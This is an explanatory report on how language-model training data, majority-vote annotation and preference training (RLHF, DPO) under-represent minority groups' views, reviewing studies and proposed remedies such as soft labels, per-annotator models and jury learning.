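Even if every sentence about blind people survived filtering, sighted people would have written many of them. Web text rarely identifies its author, and blind people do not mention their blindness each time they write about football or tax. The words "blind person" are more likely to appear when someone is discussing blind people. A model that matches the proportions of this text learns how others describe blind people, but has little information linking blind people's own writing to the words "blind person".

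Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities. People with a given identity answered open-ended questions as themselves, and people without it answered while imitating them. Four chat models, including GPT-4, then answered as someone with that identity. The researchers used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the imitators' answers.

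When models were asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, their portrayals of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true of their portrayals of non-binary people in 16 of 24. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, one model began its answer with an apology that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

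The highest count, 23 of 24, was for white people, so the effect isn't limited to marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write most of the text that mentions it. In another test that supports this explanation, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often moved the answers closer to what members of the group had written. Names usually appear next to text the person wrote, while labels appear in text about them. Using names is only a partial remedy, because no name signals that someone is blind or non-binary.

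Outsiders also write in a group's style. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies using the dialect in marketing. About 12% of the C4 documents that the program had identified as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model could learn much more from this material about how the dialect sounds in songs and advertisements than about how people speak it at home.

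The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. That figure is weak evidence, because the annotators agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Researchers can use opinion polls to check whose views a model has picked up. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues established this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with how the American public, and 60 groups within it, had answered.

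Their measure of "representativeness" is the average, over all questions, of

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is how far along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. For example, suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while a model that always picks the fourth would score 0. A perfect match scores 1.

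Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for a related model were over 65, which may partly explain the mismatch.

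Base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier people, but the differences between groups were small. The base model davinci had a match score of 0.80 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 with those earning over $100,000. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, the scores were 0.69 and 0.71. The tuned model's scores were lower for both income groups, by much more than the 0.02 gap between the groups in either model.

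The model text-davinci-003 no longer reflected a range of opinion. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, which tended to be the most common one among liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. The mathematics of preference training helps explain this kind of collapse. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought their answers slightly closer to that group's opinions, but the improvement was similar for all groups, so the gaps between them remained.

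### Asking newer models to answer as a group

Those models are long obsolete, and researchers now distinguish what a model can report about a group from how it answers in that group's place. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models to write down the percentage of a group that would choose each option. On average, 23% of the answers would have to change for GPT-4's percentages to match the group's. The figure was 55% for the probabilities GPT-4 gave to each answer, worse than the 36% from assuming an even split. The earlier method, which relied on such probabilities, had therefore underestimated how well models can estimate the spread of opinion.

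The gap is still there in 2026. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models had to answer as a typical member of a national group and also estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer. On 37% of questions, the answer they were most likely to give was not the one they gave the highest percentage. The estimated percentages were a little more evenly spread than real opinion, and the probabilities of the models' own answers were much too concentrated.

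Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the scoring. When one model stated percentages without reference to any country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so any model that spread its percentages evenly would match them well. The same problem may affect the 2023 results, where OpenAI's small model ada scored higher than the much larger davinci for every income group.

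Newer models still have trouble answering as members of a group. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemma 4, on four questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered as up to 687 types of people, defined by details such as country, sex, age and education. Their median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every type of person the same overall average was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests.

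The researchers also checked whether types of people who answered alike in the survey answered alike in the model. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The models mostly made people too similar, and when they produced large differences, these were nearly always assigned to the wrong groups. Extra training on survey answers from Mexico moved the models towards the average Mexican answer, but did not help them reproduce how Mexicans differ from one another.

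Grief-Albert and colleagues found the opposite error in tuned models, which roughly doubled the differences between groups. Their base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. Four of the six groups in that study were political or ideological, such as Democrats and very conservative people, and models may have stronger stereotypes of these groups than of groups like married women with a secondary education. Race may be especially difficult. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic description changed one model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and that racial attributes had the weakest and least stable effect.

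Models have become better at estimating what a group thinks, but when a user asks one to speak as a Black woman or a blind man, it may still give something close to the average answer, or a caricature.

### From surveys to ordinary use

All these tests resemble a survey, but people usually ask a chatbot for a story, a job reference or advice, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes in response. Santurkar and colleagues raised this problem themselves. The tuned models in their study, for example, declined to answer as little as 1% to 2% of the time, even though developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues. Grief-Albert and colleagues used open interviews, which are closer to normal conversation, but they covered only economic questions.

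A high score is not necessarily desirable either. If a model matched the opinions in UNDP's surveys perfectly, almost half of its answers about political leadership would favour men.

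## What is lost when training labels are decided by majority vote?

Developers who decide training labels by majority vote discard the minority votes before training starts, so the model can rarely learn how common the minority opinion is. A model that predicts text can learn this and give a rare opinion a matching probability.

For a hate-speech filter, three to five annotators typically judge each comment, and the model learns to reproduce the winning answer, which developers call the "ground truth" or "gold label". A comment that two of five annotators found hateful then looks exactly like one that nobody found hateful. (Preference training raises a similar problem when raters choose between answers.)

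Voting is good at removing careless mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of comments, the majority of a five-person panel is wrong on fewer than 1%. But voting removes the judgement of a well-informed minority in the same way.

### A panel of five

Suppose that every annotator is careful, and that 10% of them belong to the group that a statement insults. The developer picks five annotators at random. The probability that members of the target group hold at least three of the five places is

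10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Members therefore have a majority on under 1% of panels, though 41% of panels include at least one member (1 − 0.9⁵). If only members recognise the insult, majority voting labels over 99% of such statements "harmless". The result is the same as with the careless annotators because, in both cases, one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest.

Hiring more annotators for each statement makes it likelier that a member will see it, but less likely that members will win the vote.

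| Annotators per statement | Panels with at least one member | Panels with a majority of members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

Non-members recognise most insults at least some of the time. If 30% of them also objected to a statement, 37% of all annotators would object, but objectors would be the majority on only 27% of five-person panels.

Voting can also produce contradictory training examples. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two sentences containing the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent.

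Recruiting a representative pool of annotators does not solve the problem. Even if the pool in the example matched the population perfectly, 59% of panels would have no member of the target group. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) makes a similar argument, and adds that developers often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few prolific annotators can dominate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that only 18 people had labelled.

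### Which kinds of sexism lose the vote

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) examined two collections of posts that annotators had checked for sexism. It compared majority vote with "minority aggregation", which keeps the label that the fewest annotators chose. The study did not look at who the annotators were, so those who chose the rarer label could have been men or women.

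In one dataset, three annotators judged each of 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit and sorted the sexist ones into 11 categories. Pandya and colleagues focused on five categories that they considered harder to spot and more harmful: threats, dehumanisation and sexual objectification, backhanded compliments, condescending explanations, and support for mistreating individual women. These five made up 26.1% of the labels under minority aggregation, 10.9% under majority vote, and 12.0% when an expert settled the disagreements.

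One post described a woman driving into a garage door and joked that women are good at stunt work. The majority label was "descriptive attack", and the minority label was "backhanded compliment". Both seem reasonable, but the annotators could choose only one.

The comparison shows that when annotators disagreed, these categories were more often the minority label than the majority label. The 26.1% does not estimate how common these kinds of sexism are, because minority aggregation deliberately picks the label that fewer annotators chose. The size of the gap between minority and majority labels is less certain. In the paper's separate breakdown of its test data, condescending explanations made up 4.1% of the rarer labels and 3.3% of the majority labels, a much smaller difference than in the main comparison (4.6% and 0.9%).

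Pandya and colleagues then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels. After training on majority labels, condescending explanations fell to 0.15% of both models' predictions. After training on the rarer labels, RoBERTa used the category for 2.45% of posts. Minimising average error tends to make models predict rare categories less often.

The other collection contained 5,700 tweets that five annotators had each marked as sexist or not. Majority vote labelled 31.5% of them sexist and minority aggregation 34.3%, a gap of 2.9 percentage points. Between models trained on the two sets of labels, the gap grew to 11.9 points for BERT and 20.3 for RoBERTa. (The paper prints 9.91 for BERT, but its own percentages, 43.37 and 31.46, differ by 11.91.)

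The gap grew mostly because the models trained on the rarer labels classified far more tweets as sexist than were sexist under those labels. After training on majority labels, BERT classified tweets as sexist at exactly the rate in its data, and RoBERTa's rate was about three points lower. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that models exaggerate the majority's leniency.

### Whose judgement wins

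*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines whether majority labels represent some annotators better than others. It measures each annotator's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Majority labels often agreed poorly with a large part of the pool. When annotators judged whether posts expressed disgust, for example, 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3.

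Only one of the three datasets recorded the annotators' backgrounds. In that dataset, 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative. White annotators had an average agreement (kappa) of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators had 0.37. The differences between men and women, and between political groups, were not statistically significant.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites this study for the claim that aggregated judgements have "disproportionately high agreement with white annotators". That wording is rather strong for a difference of 0.05, about a fifth of the typical spread among annotators of the same race. The result also comes from judgements of sentiment, not hate speech. The statistical test appears to use about 2,390 scores, which is more than the number of annotators, and the study does not explain why.

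The evidence of racial bias is stronger when annotators judge Black people's own writing. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000, and used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

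Models trained on these labels learned the pattern. Among tweets not labeled "offensive", one model wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for wrongly flagging tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5% in the model trained on the other collection.

The first model was more accurate overall on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%, probably because annotators had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that flagging nearly all of them usually matched the labels. The error rates may even be too low, since flagging a harmless tweet counted as correct if annotators had wrongly labelled it offensive.

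Sap and colleagues also ran the models on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The models classified tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as those by white people. The researchers assumed that neither group's tweets were more toxic on average, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of how each group swears and jokes. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in five collections of tweets. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the collections that Sap and colleagues criticised.

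Majority vote is only part of the cause. If most annotators misread a dialect, keeping every vote would preserve their misreading. Sap and colleagues tested whether more context would help, using 1,351 tweets with five judgements each. Without information about dialect, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told annotators the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment does not prove that they understood the tweets better.

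Chatbot developers face similar disagreements when they ask people which replies are safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted simple rules to each demographic group's ratings and compared these with rules fitted to the overall majority. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe.

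In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the exchange unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The overall majority's rules were closest to those for women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees, who were the largest gender, racial, generational and educational groups among the raters.

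The rules could only be reasons to call a reply unsafe, so the method could not reveal a group more tolerant than the majority. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a model flags whatever any group considers harmful. This could help a model catch hidden insults, but it could also make it flag even more harmless tweets in African American English, because extra rules can only add flags.

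### Is dissent only noise?

Some outvoted annotators are careless or confused, and majority vote loses little by discarding their labels. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters marked a chatbot's reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked them to judge only the reply. Other raters disagreed because the instructions were vague, for instance about whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful remark. Better instructions would reduce both kinds of disagreement, but would not settle differences in what people consider harmful.

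Pandya and colleagues had an expert read 100 disputed posts from each of their collections and judge whether the disagreement had a reasonable explanation. The expert found one for 69% of the tweets and 76% of the posts from Gab and Reddit. Judgments by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, matched the expert's 87% of the time.

These figures are enough to establish that some dissent is not noise, but they rest on one expert's judgment and a generous standard. In the Gab and Reddit collection, most reasonable disagreements arose because several labels fitted the same post, as with the joke about stunt work. Letting annotators choose more than one label would resolve many of these disagreements without anyone changing their mind about sexism.

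*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a more direct test using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half the training posts. Of the disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so the workers agreed that these posts were bad but not on how bad.

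The HateXplain workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. If dissenters had misread a post, they should have highlighted different words from their colleagues. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of words that both workers in a pair highlighted by the number that at least one of them highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.59 among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive and 0.57 among pairs who gave the same label, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

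This makes misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement. Another kind of noise is still possible, because two people can notice the same slur and then choose more or less arbitrarily between two similar labels. The study also cannot show whether dissenters belonged to the groups under attack, because it had only three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds.

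### Keeping the votes

The simplest remedy is a *soft label*, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two of three call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the model learns to give those answers probabilities of 67% and 33%.

In the panel example, averaging the annotators' labels would give the hidden insult a soft label of 10% offensive. A filter that removes posts scoring above 50% would still miss it. Lowering the cut-off far enough to catch it would also remove posts that one annotator in ten had flagged by mistake, because soft labels record how many people objected but not who they were.

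Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept each annotator's labels separate. Their model shares most of its parameters across all annotators and has a small final part, called a head, for each one. It can therefore predict how every annotator would judge a post, including annotators who never labelled it. Because most parameters are shared, training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for an ordinary model and 158 for a set of separate models, one per annotator.

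The method raised the F1 score on the Gab posts from 57.3 to 59.5 because it produced fewer false alarms, although the share of hateful posts it found fell from 69% to 60%. On six emotion-detection tasks, it did better than an ordinary model on two and worse on four, though the results overlapped. It did somewhat better after the researchers excluded annotators who had supplied few labels.

These scores give little evidence of whether the method protects minority views, because the researchers pooled the heads' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the annotators' majority vote. In the panel example, the heads of target-group members could learn to flag the insult and then be outvoted again. The method's clearer benefit is that disagreement among the heads helps to identify posts on which people would disagree. A developer could send these posts to a human moderator. *Beyond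 Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a version that needs fewer resources, which groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This version outperformed both majority vote and models of individual annotators.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) also train a model to predict each annotator's ratings, but the developer then decides who votes by specifying a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers from four racial groups. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings of the post and combines them. It repeats this with new draws, then reports a typical verdict and shows who would have dissented. In the panel example, a developer could reserve three of the five seats for the group the insult targets, and the insult would probably be flagged if the predictions were accurate.

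Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments are toxic. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the people who labeled a large toxicity dataset. Using the juries changed 14% of the decisions. The researchers' model, which predicts how each juror would rate a comment, was off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

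The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. A developer could just as easily choose jurors who dislike the target group. The developer also has to know which group a comment is about, and may not recognise a coded insult any better than the original annotators.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore tried to automate that step. One model identifies the group a statement targets. Another predicts how individual members of that group would rate the statement from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), using a written description of each annotator and their answers to a short survey. A moderator can then treat a large gap between the group's predicted rating and the majority's as a sign that the majority may be wrong.

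The table compares this method with a baseline that did not use the annotators' characteristics. The scores cover only annotators who belonged to the group the statement was about.

| What the model predicted | Average error, baseline | Average error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Target group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Individual members' ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Group's average rating, when members found the statement offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

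The errors fell by about a fifth, but an error of 0.80 is still large on a scale of 0 to 4. The model that names the target group was less reliable. On 100 statements that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

Knowing an annotator's race or gender was not much use by itself. For annotators in general, a model given only the statement had an average error of 0.88. Adding race left the error at 0.88, while adding gender raised it to 1.0. Adding race, social media use and whether the person considered toxic posts a problem lowered it to 0.79, as low as adding the full set of demographic details did. This is encouraging for privacy and suggests that people's experiences and opinions provide information beyond their demographic group.

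All these methods depend on what developers record about annotators. Fleisig and colleagues list details including race, gender, religion, sexual orientation, education and politics, but not disability. A model trained on these details could recognise that a statement insults blind people without having any ratings from blind annotators to learn from.

### A test on disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues compared majority-vote labels with soft labels and separate heads on HateXplain. Neither alternative closed the gap between posts the annotators agreed on and posts they disagreed on.

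| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Matched a dissenter on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| One head per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% |

The accuracy figures almost certainly treat the majority label as the correct answer on disputed posts. The paper does not state this, but it counts matches with dissenters separately. A prediction that matched a dissenter's label would therefore have counted as an error. Predictions from the model trained on majority labels matched at least one annotator's label on about 87% of disputed posts. The paper also reports that roughly 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, which does not fit its own table.

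The annotators would not have scored much higher than the models. When three annotators split two to one, two of them match the majority label, so their accuracy is 67% on disputed posts and 100% on agreed ones. That 33-point gap is wider than the models' gap of 22 to 28 points. Some gap is unavoidable when success is measured by agreement with a narrow majority.

The results therefore show that soft labels and separate heads did not help a model predict the winner of a close vote, but not that the model failed to learn the dissenters' views. The last column is more relevant to that question, and its values barely changed, which is disappointing for both remedies. However, the researchers averaged the predictions of all 106 heads, which they note can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. They could not test jury learning because HateXplain does not record who the annotators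 were.

The heads did lower the model's confidence in its wrong predictions. On posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", that confidence averaged 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. A moderator could use low confidence as a signal to check a post again.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they collect labels, for instance by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm and by recruiting annotators from the communities under attack. Those ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

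### When members of the group disagree

Asking the target group does not always produce a clear answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. The study recruited 21 people to judge posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women, with 100 posts for each slur. Each person belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged.

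The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and 0.80 is considered high. No question scored above 0.33. When annotators imagined that a member of the group had written the post, agreement on whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech was between 0.17 and 0.20. Interviews suggested some reasons for the disagreement. For example, one transgender participant did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they thought it belonged to gay men who are not transgender.

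The study was small, and it recruited through networks for AI researchers. Missing context probably added to the disagreement. Two people read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Even so, the results are a problem for any method that represents a group by its average rating. If a developer replaces the general majority with a majority of gay annotators, transgender people may be outvoted again. Fleisig and colleagues recognise this risk, and their model also estimates how much members of a group disagree.

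Some posts have no single correct label without more information. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. For the slur against Black people, the average difference between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The tool's scores matched hostile use of the word much better than friendly use. Chance and colleagues still oppose having software guess who wrote a post, because that would support surveillance.

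Relying on the target group also means asking its members to read abuse about themselves. In the panel example, members make up only 10% of the pool. If a developer wanted three of the five annotators for every statement about the group to be members, each member would have to read 13.5 times as many of those statements as each non-member.

Muhumuza and colleagues did not measure the effects of this labelling work, but they argue that repeated exposure to slurs and threats causes psychological harm, especially when the pay is poor. They recommend fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and voluntary participation. Chance and colleagues paid participants with a $45 gift card, gave them about two weeks and encouraged breaks. Of the 54 people who completed the initial survey, 21 finished the task, but the study did not establish why the others dropped out. Fleisig and colleagues point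 out that members of a group may not be able to identify themselves safely in countries that persecute it.

Predicted ratings could reduce the burden by helping developers choose which statements most need a community's own judgement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model this way, not as a substitute for recruiting members of that community. The model can only learn to predict their reactions from ratings that some of them have already given.

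## What does training on human preferences do to minority preferences?

Preference training can remove a minority's preferred answers almost completely, even if the ratings record exactly how many people preferred them. Majority-vote labels hide the size of the minority before training starts, while preference training keeps that information through its first calculation and largely loses it in the second. The calculations usually leave out who the raters were and how strongly they felt.

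### From comparisons to a finished model

The standard method, RLHF, begins with raters who see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores with the choices. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

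The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Language models are trained to predict the next word with the same kind of loss, and in both cases minimizing it pushes the predicted probabilities to match the proportions in the data. If 80% of raters prefer a to b, the best-fitting scores make P(a over b) equal to 0.8, so a's score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher than b's.

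Finally, developers tune the language model to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. If π is the tuned model and π₀ is the model before tuning, training maximises

(average reward of π's answers) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's answers, so it grows as the model's probabilities move away from where they started. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model but has the same optimum in theory.

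### Strong and weak preferences count the same

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example. The paper proves that if the comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally, the reward model's fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. With only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score.

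Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves this information out, and the other 20% lose 10 units because they don't learn how they could afford college. The average effect of leaving it out is

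0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

Leaving the information out makes users worse off on average but wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. The comparisons record which response people prefer but not how strongly, so a mild irritation counts as much as a lost chance of going to college.

Real raters are less consistent when they care less, so their choices reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately. In the Pell Grant example, high-income users would then choose to leave the information out only 73% of the time, while low-income users would almost never do so. Leaving it out would still win, by 58% to 42%. Raising the low-income users' loss from 10 to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because they already vote for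 the information nearly every time.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations, each split evenly over a change. In one, half the people gain 3 and half lose 1, so the change helps on average. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it does harm on average. If people always choose what benefits them, both populations produce identical comparisons, and any method that uses only these comparisons must treat the populations alike.

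The Borda count does not always pick the majority's favourite, though. In another of their examples, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. A beats each rival by 60% to 40% and has the highest average value, but B wins the Borda count because it beats C by 90% to 10%. B is better for the 40% who get nothing from A, so in cases like this preference training can favour a compromise over the majority's favourite. The outcome depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Borda voting can also reward people for misreporting their preferences, so organised raters could gain extra influence.

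Researchers disagree about how badly RLHF serves users on average. Gölz and colleagues define "distortion" as the best average benefit a model could achieve divided by the average benefit it does achieve. In the worst case, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially as raters' choices become less noisy. The worst-case distortion of an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, grows only linearly. That method is designed to find answers that compare well with every rival. These worst cases may be rare, however. Haghtalab has since co-written a paper, listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

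As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested it on data in which some comparisons judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new method, which scored answers by the low end of their range, reduced this to 13%. It judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

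The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 had relabelled half the data, so the result is little evidence about social groups. The method might flag the Pell Grant question as disputed, but the developer couldn't learn from it which side had more to lose.

### How an 80/20 split becomes nearly unanimous

The reward model in the first example still contained the 80/20 split, as a lead of 1.39 points. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that tuning then exaggerates it. The model that maximises the reward minus the penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). For two answers, dividing one probability by the other gives

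π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If a share p of raters prefers a, then r(a) − r(b) is log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this gives

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Tuning therefore raises the majority's odds to the power 1/β. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and β at 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. The table shows how often the model would give each answer if both were equally likely before tuning.

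| Raters' preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 55% / 45% | 73% / 27% | 88% / 12% |
| 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 88% / 12% | 98% / 2% |
| 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 99.9% / 0.1% | 99.9999% / 0.0001% |

The starting model also matters, but in the last case it would have to make the minority's answer about a million times as likely as the majority's for the two to be equally likely after training.

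These figures assume that the reward model fits the raters' split perfectly, that tuning reaches the exact optimum, and that only two answers are possible. A deployed model may fall short of them if developers stop tuning early, or because a reward model that must score countless answers can't match every split. A chatbot can also describe both views in one answer, which raters on both sides might prefer. The exact percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any particular chatbot, but their direction fits the near-unanimous survey answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

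The same narrowing affects non-political answers. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often reused the same name and family relationship, and in both of the stories they print, a Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father. The doctor in both stories is a woman, so the dominant answer need not be the traditional stereotype.

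Narrowing can also be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement was probably random. Exaggerating the majority's choice, like taking a vote among annotators, removes random errors along with a minority's considered views.

### Separating variety from caution

Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning. They point out that the KL penalty does two jobs, since it encourages varied answers and also keeps answers plausible by the starting model's standards. Their method gives each job its own setting and maximises

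(average reward) + α × (entropy of π) − β × (cross-entropy between π and π₀)

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely its answers are under the starting model. Training now raises the majority's odds to the power 1/α. If α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. If α is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, apart from the starting model's influence.

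The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with β at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the "temperature", which makes each word choice more random but soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of variety and quality than raising the temperature on all nine pairs of measures. On hard school-mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, its success rate was 10% higher than that of standard DPO because its answers covered a wider range of approaches.

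The benefit for minorities is less certain. Quality fell at high values of α, so the researchers recommend a middle setting. But with α doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, an 80/20 split among raters would still become 99.9/0.1 in the model's answers. Only the highest setting they tried would come close to the raters' proportions, at about 78/22. Their main tests measured how varied the answers were, not whether they matched what any social group wanted.

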